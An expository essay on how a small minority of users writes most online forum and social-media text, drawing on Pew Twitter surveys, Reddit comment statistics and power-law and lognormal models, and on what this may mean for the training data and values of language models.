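# How a Small Minority Writes Most Online Text, and What That Means for the Values Language Models Learn

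## Who writes online, and how their text reaches a language model

On most online forums, a small share of users writes most of the text. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from very large collections of text that include forum pages. People who post a lot therefore supply more of the material than people who only read, which raises the question of whose outlook the models pick up.

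StopSmokingCenter, a free forum for people giving up cigarettes, is a well-documented example. Van Mierlo (2014), in *The 1% Rule in Four Digital Health Social Networks*, counted the posts that its 44,870 registered members wrote between September 2001 and August 2012. Some 36,900 members never posted, and another 3,476 averaged only 1.7 posts each. About 4,000 wrote roughly 30 posts each. The most active 1%, 449 members, wrote 385,361 posts, about 860 each and 75% of the forum's total. An earlier study of the forum, which van Mierlo summarises, suggests who was in these groups. It found that most first posts came from people who had just quit and were struggling, and that the quick replies came from experienced quitters.

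A *lurker* is someone who reads a site or discussion but posts nothing during the period measured. A *prolific poster* is among the most active few percent of a site's users, by number of posts or comments. Occasional posters fall in between. The same person can be in different groups on different sites or at different times. Someone who lurks on a quit-smoking forum may write every day on a football forum, and a member who posted in 2003 and then only read counts as a lurker in a study covering only 2004. Researchers choose where "the most active few percent" begins, so every figure needs a stated cut-off. Van Mierlo uses "lurker" more loosely, for the bottom 90% of members, including the 3,476 who did post. He could not count visitors who read without registering, so the true proportion of silent readers was higher than his data show.

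### The 90-9-1 rule

People usually summarise this pattern as the 90-9-1 rule, in which 90% of users lurk, 9% contribute now and then, and 1% write almost everything. Jakob Nielsen, a web usability consultant, wrote the best-known version of the rule in an October 2006 newsletter column, which Slade (2007) copied to a mailing list in *Jakob Nielsen on Participation Inequality on the Web*. Nielsen credited the underlying observation to Will Hill, a former colleague who had studied unequal participation in the early 1990s, and took numbers from a later study that Hill had worked on. That study, *The dynamics of mass interaction* (Whittaker, Terveen and colleagues, 1998), analysed more than two million messages on Usenet, a network of discussion groups older than the web.

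The Usenet numbers do not closely match the 90-9-1 rule. The most active 3% of posters wrote 25% of the messages, and people who posted exactly once wrote 27%. Part of the mismatch arises because the Usenet percentages are shares of posters, while the rule's are shares of all users, including lurkers. If nine in ten users lurk, the most active 1% of users are the same people as the most active 10% of posters. It is easy to confuse the two measures when comparing sites, because many datasets omit people who only read.

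Nielsen wrote that participation "often more or less follows" the rule, put Wikipedia at 99.8-0.2-0.003, and thought one might hope for 80-16-4 on a well-designed site. Nearly two decades later, Kim and Noh (2025), in *Disproportionate Voices*, still described the rule as "not rigorously tested". Van Mierlo concluded that it held on all four health forums he studied, but his method could not have contradicted the 90-9-1 split. He set the group sizes himself by ranking members by activity and cutting the ranking at 1% and 10%, so the method measured only how much each group wrote. He also found that 19.4% of members across the four forums had posted at least once, about twice the 10% expected under the rule.

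Other communities depart further from it. *Using a Facebook Forum to Cope With Narcolepsy After Pandemrix Vaccination* describes a support group of 774 people, of whom 59.7% had written at least one post or comment. Lurkers were a minority, but ten members still wrote 35% of all the comments.

*Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) counted 89,346 users who had posted on r/ChatGPT, a forum on the discussion site Reddit. Most had posted only once, and about half of each day's posts came from first-time posters. Five posts were enough to put a user in the top 2%. If prolific posters are defined as the top few percent, the term covers both that user and a StopSmokingCenter member with 860 posts, though the two have little in common.

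### People, accounts and authors

These studies count accounts or user names, which don't always correspond to individual people. One very active person who writes under four names is counted as four moderately active users, which makes posting look more equal than it is. An account that several people share has the opposite effect. Some accounts are run by programs rather than people.

Researchers can only partly correct for this. Van Mierlo removed the accounts of the forum's paid moderators before counting. Kim and Noh, who collected 260 million comments from the South Korean news site Naver News, had to use partly masked identifiers rather than the actual accounts. They searched for users who kept posting the same or similar comments, as a crude bot would, and found too few to change their main results. That check is reasonable for comments written between 2008 and 2020, but it would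 work less well today because a chatbot can produce many comments that don't repeat each other.

For a language model, the relevant unit is the *author*, the person who wrote the words, even if they used several names. Authors are harder to count than accounts because training collections usually store text by document or web page, and a single forum page may hold posts by dozens of people. The moderators whom van Mierlo left out are also authors, and anyone who copied the forum's public pages would have copied their posts along with the members'.

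### From a forum post to a language model

A language model predicts what comes next in a stretch of text. It works in *tokens*, which may be whole words, parts of words, single characters or punctuation marks. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* estimates that 100 tokens make about 75 English words.

A *corpus* is the collection of text that developers train a model on. They gather much of it with crawlers, programs that download web pages automatically, and many also use Common Crawl, a public archive of crawled pages. A forum post can enter a corpus this way if its page is open to the public and the site has not asked crawlers to stay out. The page must then pass the developer's filters, which typically remove duplicates and low-quality text. Crawlers could reach posts on StopSmokingCenter because anyone could read them without registering, but they are much less likely to reach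 posts on a password-protected forum.

*Pretraining* is the first and largest stage of training. The model predicts the next token of a passage from the corpus, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to make the actual next token more likely. This repeats across the whole corpus. By default, each author counts in proportion to the amount of their text in the corpus. We call this *text-volume weighting*.

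A pretrained model continues text and has had little training in answering questions as an assistant would. In *post-training*, developers shape how the model responds to users by training it on example answers to imitate, pairs of better and worse answers, and tasks with rewards for good results.

Pretraining uses far more data than post-training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models whose training data anyone can inspect. The developers pretrained them on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, which would be more than four trillion words if it were all English prose. A shorter intermediate stage of 100 billion tokens followed, weighted towards mathematics, code and general knowledge. For post-training, *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports 45 billion tokens, less than 1% of the pretraining total. These sizes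 don't directly measure each stage's influence, because post-training comes last and developers choose its data to change how the model behaves.

The share of forum text in a corpus depends on who assembled it. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) lists a pretraining mix in which 11.9% of the tokens come from Reddit and 6.0% from Wikipedia. That mix was used for small research models, so it is weak evidence about what commercial models are trained on.

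Little public information is available about the training data of commercial models, although European Union law now requires developers to publish a summary of it. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text and includes "community and general-interest sites" among the most relevant sources that the company's crawler visited, but does not name the sites. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content Claude Opus 5* (2026) also reports more than 10 trillion tokens. Its list of crawled sources mentions technical documentation, reference works and mathematics sites, but not forums. This omission may mean that forums matter less in that corpus, or only that the list is short.

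The research group AIAL assessed 38 such summaries for *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) and found that no developer had named the specific websites it crawls, although the official template calls for them. AIAL pointed to Reddit, which sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly copying its users' comments to train Claude. Anthropic's summaries contain nothing that would help an outsider check the allegation.

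Text can also reach a model without being posted publicly. Both companies train on some of the conversations people have with their products, subject to privacy settings, so a person who has never posted on a forum may still have written part of a training corpus. Both also use synthetic text, which is generated by other AI models and so has no human author in the ordinary sense.

### Three separate claims

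The concern about prolific posters and language models combines three claims: a few people write most of the posts, those people hold unusual views, and models take on those views. It is easy to move from one claim to the next without evidence. Nielsen moves from the first to the second in a single sentence of his column, writing that readers almost always hear from the same 1% of users, who "almost certainly differ from ...". He may well have been right, but the column includes no data on this difference.

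Concentration is the easiest of the three to establish because it takes only a log of who posted what, but that log contains no direct evidence of anyone's opinions. The seasoned quitters who answered newcomers at StopSmokingCenter clearly differed from them in experience. Whether they also differed in politics, or in how they thought a smoker should be treated, can't be determined from post counts.

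To show that prolific posters hold unusual views, a researcher needs a measure of views and a group to compare these posters with. That group should ideally include lurkers, but they leave no text, so in practice this requires a survey. An easier method is to compare heavy posters with light ones, as Kim and Noh did for hostility. They measured inequality from the number of comments per user, then separately ran a program that detects insults and hateful language on samples from the most active 10% of commenters and the least active 40%. The inequality figures depend only on comment counts, so they would be the same however polite the heavy commenters were. The hostility results don't show whether heavy commenters hold unusual views either, because they measure tone, and a rude commenter can hold common opinions.

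Oswald, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *The Tip of the Iceberg*, argue that the gap between the few who write about politics and the many who read misleads citizens and researchers about public opinion, because they draw conclusions about everyone from the few whose posts they see. They also think the error can spread to people who do not use social media, and even to legislators, as Iyer (2025) explains in *What a New Study Reveals About the 'Production-Consumption Gap' on Social Media*. Their argument is about people forming beliefs about what others think, and applying it to a language model that learns to predict the same posts would require further evidence.

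Evidence that prolific posters affect a model's answers has to come from the models. The cleanest experiment would train two models on corpora that differ only in how much of the text prolific posters wrote, and then compare the models' answers. The makeup of a corpus isn't enough to predict those answers, because filters may remove the angriest posts before training starts, and post-training may teach the model to decline to take sides. A model that has learned to predict arguments from both sides of a dispute can also produce either, depending on the prompt, so its ability to write like a partisan is poor evidence that it will answer a neutral question like one.

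The claims can also fail independently. No small group dominates posting on r/ChatGPT, but the people who post there may still differ from those who only read, and a model trained on the forum would learn only from the posters. Conversely, a few hundred members might write three quarters of a forum while thinking much like everyone else. Weighting opinions by text volume would then count those members more heavily without changing the overall balance of opinion.

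## How much of the text the most active users write

Researchers usually report unequal posting as a *top share*, the fraction of all posts written by the most active users, such as the top 10%. On Twitter and Reddit, the most active 10% to 25% of users wrote between 80% and 98% of the posts counted. These percentages depend heavily on how researchers define a user and a post.

The best evidence on Twitter, now called X, comes from Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. Its researchers surveyed American adults, asked the Twitter users among them for their account names, and measured how often those accounts posted. Unlike a collection of tweets, this sample includes people who never tweet. In *Sizing Up Twitter Users*, Wojcik and Hughes (2019) studied 2,791 adults and estimated that the most active 10% wrote 80% of the tweets. The median user tweeted twice a month, and the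 median member of the top 10% 138 times.

Later Pew Research Center studies found even more concentration. *Differences in How Democrats and Republicans Behave on Twitter* (2020) found that the top 10% of users wrote 92% of tweets, and *The Behaviors and Attitudes of U.S. Adults on Twitter* (2021) found that the top 25% wrote 97%. After Elon Musk bought the site, 20% of its American adult users wrote 98% of that group's tweets, according to Pew's *How U.S. adults on Twitter use the site* (2023), as quoted in Techdirt's *The Shrinking Twitter* (2023). Pew also published two figures for tweets about national politics, in *National Politics on Twitter* (2019) and in Hughes (2019), *A small group of prolific users account for a majority*.

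Pew Research Center (2024) measured video posting on TikTok, and *Super-Linear Growth and Rising Inequality in Online Social Communities* (Machado, Pacheco and colleagues, 2025) counted comments on Reddit.

| Site and source | Period | Who counts as a user | What counts as a post | Top share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter, Wojcik and Hughes | Survey in Nov–Dec 2018 | 2,791 US adults with public or private accounts | Tweets | Top 10% wrote 80% |
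| Twitter, Pew Research Center | Nov 2019–Sept 2020 | 3,518 US adults with public accounts | Tweets | Top 10% wrote 92% |
| Twitter, Pew Research Center | June–Sept 2021 | 917 US adults with public accounts | Original tweets, retweets, replies and quote tweets | Top 25% wrote 97% |
| Twitter, Pew Research Center | From Musk's purchase to spring 2023 | US adults on Twitter | Tweets, including retweets | Top 20% wrote 98% |
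| Twitter, Pew Research Center | June 2018–June 2019 | 2,427 US adults with public accounts | Tweets mentioning national politics | 10% wrote 97% |
| Twitter, Hughes | June 2018–June 2019 | US adults with public accounts | Tweets mentioning national politics | A group of 6% wrote 73% |
| TikTok, Pew Research Center | Published Feb 2024 | US adults on TikTok | Public videos | Top 25% made 98% |
| Reddit, Machado and colleagues | Single months in 2021 | About 10 million accounts that commented that month | Comments | Top 20% wrote 84% |

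Posting on Twitter may have become more concentrated, but the rise from 80% to 92% isn't enough to establish this, because the two studies used different methods. Wojcik and Hughes included private accounts and relied on the summary statistics that Twitter supplied for every account. The 2020 study covered only public accounts, over a fixed ten months.

### Where "10% of users produce 97% of political tweets" comes from

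The most widely repeated of these figures is that 10% of users produce 97% of political tweets. The psychologist Jay Van Bavel stated it in the present tense in a 2025 Guardian article, *Are a few people ruining the internet for the rest of us?* (text from News Sniffer's copy). By July 2026 the claim had apparently become much broader. The University of Bath's *The (not so) funhouse mirror factory* (2026) attributes "over 90% of political content online" to 10% of users.

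The number comes from Pew's 2019 study of national politics. Pew collected 1.1 million tweets that 2,427 survey respondents posted between 10 June 2018 and 9 June 2019, a year that included the midterm elections. About 13% of the tweets mentioned national politics, and 10% of the users wrote 97% of those. In round numbers, some 240 people wrote nearly all of about 140,000 tweets. (Pew weighted its sample to match American Twitter users, so the counts are only approximate.)

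Pew identified political tweets with a program that classified each tweet by its wording, then added every tweet that mentioned the username of a member of Congress or another prominent national politician. A reply wishing a senator happy birthday therefore counted as political. A tweet about abortion or taxes counted only if it also mentioned a national politician, party or institution, or an organised political activity such as voting. Tweets solely about state or local politics did not count.

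One study found that, among American adults with public Twitter accounts in 2018–19, 10% wrote 97% of the tweets that mentioned national politics. The study did not cover other countries or sites, and it left out the accounts of politicians, newspapers and campaign groups, which write a good deal of the political material on Twitter.

The 97% figure is high partly because only 39% of the users tweeted about national politics at all during the year. The 10% who wrote nearly all of these tweets were therefore about a quarter of those who wrote any. Political tweeting was still very concentrated within this smaller group, but less than it was among all users.

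Hughes chose his 6% differently. He called people prolific political tweeters if they had posted at least ten tweets during the year and at least a quarter of those mentioned national politics. Someone with 12 tweets, four of them political, would qualify, but someone with 5,000 tweets, 1,000 of them political, would not. Hughes's group wrote 73% of the political tweets, so the 6% who wrote the most political tweets must have written at least that share, and probably more.

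The definition of politics also matters. A later Pew study, which The Media Leader's *Pew* summarises, classified 33% of American adults' tweets between May 2020 and May 2021 as political, compared with 13% in the 2019 report. A presidential election, a broader definition or both could explain the increase. A broader definition might change the share of political tweets that the most active users write, because people who rarely mention politicians may often discuss immigration or the police.

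### Why the percentages are hard to compare

Whether a study counts lurkers has the largest effect on these figures. On StopSmokingCenter, 1% of members wrote 75% of the posts, but they were nearly 6% of the members who ever posted. Pew's samples include people who never tweet, but the Reddit data contain only people who commented. Suppose that for every Reddit commenter in a given month, one other person read the site without commenting. The commenters who wrote 84% of the comments would then be 10% of users, close to the 2019 figure for Twitter.

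The length of the period a study covers also affects how concentrated posting looks. A shorter period tends to make posting look more concentrated if the study includes everyone with an account, because more of the occasional posters happen to write nothing in that time. If the study includes only people who posted, a shorter period leaves out those occasional posters, and posting can look more equal.

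In *Persistent Structural Inequality of Online Interactions Across Platforms*, Pecile, Di Martino and colleagues (2026) divided data from X, YouTube and Gab, a lightly moderated social network, into five-day windows and measured inequality in each. Inequality stayed fairly steady over time within each dataset. In some windows, however, the number of posts per user did not follow a *heavy-tailed distribution*, in which rare, very large values make up much of the total. The researchers suggest that a few days may be too short for the most active users to get far ahead of everyone else.

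The most active users can also change over time, even when the level of inequality stays steady. If a different group posts heavily each week, posting will be much less unequal over the whole year than in any single week. A language model trained on many years of posts learns from the combined text, so the share written by the most active users in one week or month may overstate how much of the training text a few people wrote.

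Many posts also contain no new writing. In Pew's 2021 study, 49% of the posts by the top 25% were retweets, which pass on someone else's tweet. Another 33% were replies and 14% were original tweets, so only about half of these users' posts contained words they had written themselves. This doesn't necessarily mean that their 97% share of posts exaggerates their share of the writing, because retweets and replies also made up most of what less active users posted. To find their share of new text, a researcher would have to recount both groups' posts without the retweets.

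The table also has no figures for words, which are closer to what matters in training. Suppose the top 10% of users write 80% of the posts. They would write 67% of the words if their posts were half as long as other people's, and 89% if their posts were twice as long.

Most of the Twitter samples are small for estimating how much the most active users write. The top 25% in the 2021 study were about 230 people, and Pew Research Center (2023) collected tweets from only 639 accounts that had tweeted at least once. A few unusually active people can noticeably change estimates from samples this small. A sample of a thousand is also likely to miss the one user in ten thousand who posts all day, so it can underestimate how much the few most active users write. The Reddit data avoid this problem because they cover nearly the whole site.

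### Larger Reddit communities are more unequal

Machado and colleagues studied Reddit comments from December 2005 to December 2021, taken from the public archive Pushshift. They concentrated on 2021, when Reddit had the most users. For each month, they counted each user's comments in each *subreddit*, a Reddit community devoted to one topic. A typical month had about 200,000 subreddits and 10 million commenters. They left out users' profile pages and the posts that start discussions.

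Across Reddit, 20% of a month's commenters wrote 84% of the comments, and about half wrote only one comment each. About a quarter of subreddits had a single active user, while the largest had more than a million.

The study's main question was how activity changes with the size of a community. Every active user has by definition written at least one comment, so Machado and colleagues subtracted one comment per user and looked at the remainder. The remainder grew faster than the number of users, and the following formula described it well:

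C = U + 0.33 × U^1.27

Here U is the number of people who commented in a subreddit during the month, and C is the number of comments they wrote. A subreddit with 100 active users would typically have about 214 comments, or 2.1 per user. One with 10,000 active users would typically have nearly 50,000, or 5.0 per user. Individual subreddits vary widely around these values.

A small core of users wrote a disproportionate share of the extra comments. Machado and colleagues measured this concentration with the *Gini coefficient*, which is 0 when everyone posts equally and 1 when one user posts everything. They adjusted it for group size because its maximum is lower in very small groups. The coefficient rose with the number of active users, then levelled off in the largest subreddits. In small subreddits, the most active 40% of users might write 60% of the comments, while in larger ones 20% or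 fewer often wrote that share.

Machado and colleagues used two simulations to test whether this result was a statistical artifact. Extremely active people are rare, so a large group is more likely than a small one to include some. The average number of comments and the Gini coefficient could therefore rise with group size even if people behaved the same way in every group.

One simulation used artificial subreddits of realistic sizes and gave each member a comment count drawn at random from all subreddits combined. The other kept each real user's comment counts and each subreddit's number of users, but randomly reassigned which subreddit each count belonged to. For example, if a user had written forty comments in a football subreddit and two in a cooking subreddit, those counts could be reassigned to any two subreddits.

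Both simulations produced almost the same distribution of comments in small and large subreddits, except among the rarest heavy commenters. In the real data, the distributions differed throughout their range, so chance alone doesn't explain why larger subreddits are more unequal. The second simulation is more informative because it also rules out that the pattern comes simply from some people being more talkative wherever they go.

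The simulations don't show that growth makes a community more unequal, because the study mainly compares subreddits of different sizes, and large subreddits may cover subjects that attract heavy commenters. Automated accounts also complicate the comparison. Machado and colleagues found user names with around 10 million comments in a month, or about four every second, and suggested that bots may be especially common in large communities. But some of these totals might combine many people's comments under the placeholder name that Reddit displays for deleted accounts.

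The average subreddit is a poor guide for anyone collecting text, because most comments come from large subreddits, where a small core of users writes a larger share of the comments. A comment picked at random is therefore likely to come from a more unequal community than the average subreddit.

### Estimating the share of the top 1%

The published Reddit figure is for the top 20% of users, but a corpus might depend on a far smaller group. Estimating the share of the top 1% requires assuming a shape for the whole distribution. A common choice is a *power law*, in which the number of users who wrote x posts is proportional to x^(−g). When the exponent g is smaller, this number falls more slowly as x grows, so there are more heavy posters.

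*Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, a standard introduction to the subject, derives the top share in a few steps. Let m be the smallest number of posts that a user can have. The fraction of users who wrote at least x posts is

p = (x/m)^(−(g−1))

and, if g is greater than 2, the fraction of all posts that these users wrote is

W = (x/m)^(−(g−2))

Combining the two equations to remove x gives the top share directly:

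W = p^((g−2)/(g−1))

On Reddit, the most active 20% of commenters write 84% of the comments (p = 0.20, W = 0.84), which gives an exponent g of about 2.12. With that exponent, the top 10% would write 78% of the comments and the top 1% would write 61%. About 54% of commenters would write only one comment in a month, close to the observed half.

As g falls towards 2, the exponent in the top-share formula approaches zero, so W approaches 1 for any group, however small. At 2 or below, the formula no longer applies, because the theoretical average number of posts is infinite. The average of any real dataset is finite, but it is unreliable because a single enormous value can dominate the total. Surnames in the United States, for example, have an exponent of about 1.94, and the most common 1% of surnames cover about 75% of the population.

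It therefore matters whether an exponent is above or below 2, and the Reddit study is confusing on this point. Machado and colleagues report an exponent of 1.44 for the number of comments that a user writes in a single subreddit, and add that in this range the mean is infinite. That would be true if 1.44 were g. But they fitted it to the *cumulative* curve, which shows the fraction of users with at least x comments. The exponent of that curve is g−1, as the first equation above shows, so g is about 2.44 and the mean is finite. (The standard deviation is still infinite, because that requires only that g be 3 or less.)

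A rough calculation supports this reading. In a group of n users, the most active user should write on the order of n^(1/(g−1)) comments. If g were 1.44, the most active user in a subreddit of 10,000 would write about a billion comments in a month. If g were 2.44, that user would write about 600, which is possible.

With g at 2.44, the top 20% would write 61% of the comments and the top 1% would write 24%. These shares are well below the site-wide figures because the 1.44 comes from counting each user's comments separately in each subreddit. A person who writes 100 comments in each of five subreddits therefore appears as five moderately heavy commenters. Adding up each person's comments across the site gives the higher site-wide shares.

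### Power law or lognormal?

The estimate of 61% for the top 1% assumes that Reddit activity follows a power law. A *lognormal* distribution, in which the logarithm of each user's activity follows a bell curve, often fits similar data about as well and gives a much lower estimate.

The top share of a lognormal depends only on σ, the standard deviation of the natural logarithm of activity. The formula is

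W = Φ(σ − z)

where z is the number of standard deviations above the mean at which the top group begins, and Φ is the fraction of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. It works because counting posts instead of people gives more weight to active users, which shifts the bell curve up by σ standard deviations without changing its width.

Hogg and Szabo (2008), in *Diversity of Online Community Activities*, provide a realistic value for σ of 1.70. They studied Essembly, a political website where users voted on short statements, and found that the activity rates of 4,719 users fitted a lognormal almost perfectly. The top 10% of users begins 1.282 standard deviations above the mean, so its share of activity is Φ(1.70 − 1.282), or 66%. The top 1% begins at 2.326, so its share is 27%. Most of the activity was voting, so these figures show what a typical spread implies, not how much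 users wrote.

Fitting a lognormal to the Reddit figure, where the top 20% write 84%, gives a σ of about 1.84. The table below compares the results.

| Most active users | Power law fitted to Reddit (g = 2.12) | Lognormal fitted to Reddit (σ = 1.84) | Lognormal with Essembly's spread (σ = 1.70) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 20% | 84% | 84% | 80% |
| Top 10% | 78% | 71% | 66% |
| Top 1% | 61% | 31% | 27% |
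| Top 0.1% | 47% | 10% | 8% |

The two Reddit columns agree on the top 20% because both were fitted to that figure. They differ only slightly on the top 10%, but much more on smaller groups of the most active users. Among 10 million commenters, the top 0.1% is 10,000 accounts, which wrote nearly half of the comments if the power law is right and about a tenth if the lognormal is. A direct count of those accounts' comments would be far better evidence than either formula.

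The two shapes are hard to tell apart on a graph. When both axes are logarithmic, a power law is a straight line and a lognormal is a curve, but the curve can be very gentle. With σ at 1.70, the slope changes by only about 0.8 for each tenfold increase in activity. The bend is clearest among the heaviest users, but they are so few that random variation can hide it. Machado and colleagues describe overall user activity on Reddit as consistent with either distribution. Pecile and colleagues found that their data were closer to a power law than to an exponential, a distribution in which very large values are much rarer. That result is good evidence of a heavy tail, but a lognormal with a wide spread could produce it too.

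The same data can show both a lognormal and a power law. On Essembly, users' rates of activity were lognormal, but their total numbers of votes were close to a power law with g = 1.45. Hogg and Szabo explain that a user's total depends on both how fast they vote and how long they stay on the site, and that combining the two gives the totals a longer tail than the rates.

These calculations can give very different results for a single site, such as Bluesky, a social network similar to Twitter. *The Dawn of Decentralized Social Media* (2024) analysed original posts from one day in March 2024 and found a power law with g at 2.53. The top 10% of that day's posters would then have written about 45% of the posts. Over roughly the site's first year, *I'm in the Bluesky Tonight* (2024) found an average of 99 posts per account but a median of only 8. The half of accounts with 8 posts or fewer therefore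 wrote at most about 4% of the total, whatever the shape of the distribution. If the distribution was lognormal, the top 10% wrote around 80% of the posts. Some of those accounts may have been bots or news organisations, since a few posted as many as 5,000 times a day.

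## Why a few users come to write so much

A heavy-tailed distribution of posts can have several causes, and post counts alone can't distinguish between them. The cause matters when the posts are used to train a language model. If some people post more only because they have more spare time, their views may be ordinary. If they post more because they enjoy arguments that drive others away, the model will learn disproportionately from people who enjoy such arguments.

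### How often people act and how long they stay

The simplest explanation is that people differ in how often they take part and how long they stay. Hogg and Szabo built a model from these two quantities, using records from the political voting site Essembly from August 2005 to December 2006. Most of its 15,424 users were active for less than a day. The model describes the 4,762 who stayed longer and cast most of the votes.

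For each of these users,

total actions = actions per day × days active

Actions per day followed a lognormal distribution with σ = 1.70, so a user one standard deviation above the median acted about 5.5 times as often as the median user. Days active roughly followed an exponential distribution with an average of 124 days, as would happen if every user had the same chance of quitting each day (about 0.8%), however long they had been there. The two were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.06.

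Multiplying how often people vote by how long they stay spreads the totals out further. Someone who votes ten times a day for 300 days casts 3,000 votes, while someone who votes once a day for ten days casts ten. The first person votes 10 times as often and stays 30 times as long, so they cast 300 times as many votes. The result is close to the power law seen in the vote totals, although strictly the multiplication gives a curve that bends slightly.

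The fitted values also show that how often people acted matters more than how long they stayed. If only length of stay had varied, the top 10% would have accounted for about 33% of all actions. If only pace had varied, they would have accounted for the 66% calculated earlier. With both varying, the figure is about 75%.

The model doesn't explain why one person is faster than another, because it estimates each user's pace from the same activity it is meant to explain. It also assigns each user a single pace, although people sped up and slowed down over time. Only 1.8% of the actions created a new statement for others to vote on. A post can take half an hour to write, far longer than a vote, so the spread in how much people write could be quite different from the spread in these actions.

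On Reddit, posting is more concentrated among a few users in larger subreddits, so differences in how quickly individuals post can't fully explain why some write so much. People may also respond to the discussion they find when they arrive.

### Who speaks up in a political discussion

The political scientist Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann proposed the best-known theory of why people keep quiet, the *spiral of silence*. People who think their opinion is unpopular avoid voicing it. The opinion then seems rarer than it is, so more of the people who hold it fall silent. The economist Timur Kuran offered a more general account, in which speakers weigh what they stand to gain or lose from the issue itself, how speaking will affect their reputation, and how much they need to say what they really think. In this account, a person may speak against the group if the need to be honest outweighs the harm to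 their reputation.

In *Disentangling participation in online political discussions with a collective field experiment*, Oswald, Schulz and Lorenz-Spreen (2025) studied lurkers as well as posters by creating new communities and surveying the people who joined. They admitted 520 Americans recruited through Reddit advertisements and randomly assigned them to six private subreddits of about 87 people each. Over four weeks in June and July 2024, the researchers posted 20 political statements, half left-leaning and half right-leaning, in each subreddit for members to discuss. Participants also answered a weekly survey about their group and its discussions.

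By the end, 331 people had written 5,819 comments, an average of nearly 18 each, and the most active person had written 114. The other 189 people wrote nothing. The researchers left out of the analysis those who had also ignored the weekly surveys, because they had probably stopped paying attention, and counted the rest as lurkers.

A person's comment count reflects both whether they post at all and how much they post once they have started. The researchers used a *hurdle model*, which has a separate equation for each:

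log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b·x

log λ = c + d·x

p is the probability that a person writes at least one comment, and x is something about that person, such as how toxic they found the discussion. The first equation uses everyone, while the second uses only people who commented. λ determines how many comments those people are likely to write, through a Poisson distribution that starts at one instead of zero. Since b and d can have opposite signs, the same perception can make people less likely to start posting but lead them to post more if they do.

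Oswald and colleagues found that people who saw the group as polarized or the discussion as toxic were more likely to stay silent. Among those who did comment, however, the strongest predictors of a high comment count were these same two perceptions and the belief that the group was not knowledgeable. Demographic characteristics did not predict who stayed silent, but among commenters, men and people with a strong interest in politics wrote more.

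The researchers propose that unpleasant discussions put off people who are sensitive to toxicity, leaving a group of active users who mind it less. The heavy commenters reported more toxicity than the light commenters did, so they noticed it, or thought they did. If the researchers are right, it bothered them less.

The evidence for this is only correlational. Participants gave their impressions during the four weeks, so someone who wrote 100 comments may have formed a worse impression because they had many more chances to get into an argument. The researchers also tested each predictor in a separate model, which leaves open the possibility that political interest, for example, leads people both to notice polarization and to comment more.

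Participants' perceptions of toxicity also correlated only weakly (0.15) with the scores an automated classifier gave their groups' comments. These perceptions still predicted posting after the researchers removed the part that the classifier's scores could explain. But the discussions were fairly polite, with an average toxicity score of only 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the result might not hold in a hostile forum.

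The findings fit the spiral of silence poorly. That theory implies that people who feel out of step with a group will say less, but among participants who commented, those who saw a larger gap between their own views and the group's wrote more. The test was weak, though, because most participants were liberal and few were far from the majority. Kuran's account fits better, since it allows that some people may value speaking their mind enough to do so among opponents. But it can fit almost any pattern if people vary enough in how much they value honesty and reputation, and the experiment did not measure those values directly.

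The experiment also suggests that a person's past on Reddit is a poor guide to how many comments they will write in a new community. The number of comments a person wrote in the study correlated only weakly (0.14) with the logarithm of their karma, a running score that Reddit bases on votes. Karma is only a rough measure of past posting, because it reflects popularity as well as quantity. With participants' consent, the researchers also collected 62,981 comments that they had written elsewhere on Reddit. People who wrote long comments elsewhere tended to write long ones in the study too (a correlation of 0.56).

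### Upvotes, payments and civility reminders

People who start out alike could end up posting very different amounts if early success encourages some of them. In the Reddit experiment, participants whose earlier comments had received more upvotes than downvotes tended to comment more the next day. Each new comment can earn more upvotes, so a few lucky early ones could eventually lead someone to post far more than others. But the researchers did not assign the votes at random. People who write well may get more upvotes and also enjoy writing, in which case they would have posted more anyway.

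The researchers did assign payments at random. In two of the six communities, members could earn $2 for every day on which they wrote at least one serious comment, up to $40 in total. Posting was more equal in these communities than in the two control communities, as measured by the Gini coefficient. The payment was well designed to make posting more equal, because only the first serious comment each day earned money. Even so, the effect was limited. Money may not help people who feel they have nothing to say, and some participants told the researchers that they "could not add anything" or found the discussions intimidatingly sophisticated.

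Payment may also have changed who wrote the most. In the paid communities, people who saw the discussion as respectful and constructive wrote more, whereas in the full sample, people who wrote more had a more negative impression of the discussion. This may be because people who aren't paid have little reason to post unless they enjoy arguing.

In two other communities, the researchers reminded members to stay civil and avoid harassment, and switched on Reddit's automatic moderation tools. Neither the inequality of posting nor the toxicity of the comments fell. The discussions were already polite, which left little room for improvement, and the researchers did not enforce the reminder by removing rude comments. Each condition had only two communities, and similar communities can come to differ by chance, so both the payment and reminder results are uncertain.

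*Online discussions*, the Max Planck Society's summary of the experiment, also suggests limiting how many comments each person can post. The experiment did not test such limits, but a social network for AI agents has since introduced some.

### Concentrated posting among AI agents

Moltbook, which opened in January 2026, works much like Reddit, but its users are AI agents. These are language models connected to software that lets them act with little supervision. The agents typically run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that prompts them at regular intervals to follow a checklist. If a few agents write most of the posts there too, heavy posting may not depend on human motives such as anger or a wish for approval.

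Activity on Moltbook was concentrated from the start. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) covers the site's first three and a half days, when 6,159 agents wrote at least one post or comment. The Gini coefficient was 0.839, and the estimated power-law exponent g was 1.70. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) found nearly the same exponent, 1.72, for discussion posts over 60 days, and the top 1% of agents wrote 31.7% of those posts. In *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (2026), which counted all posts and comments over 23 days, the top 1% wrote 76%.

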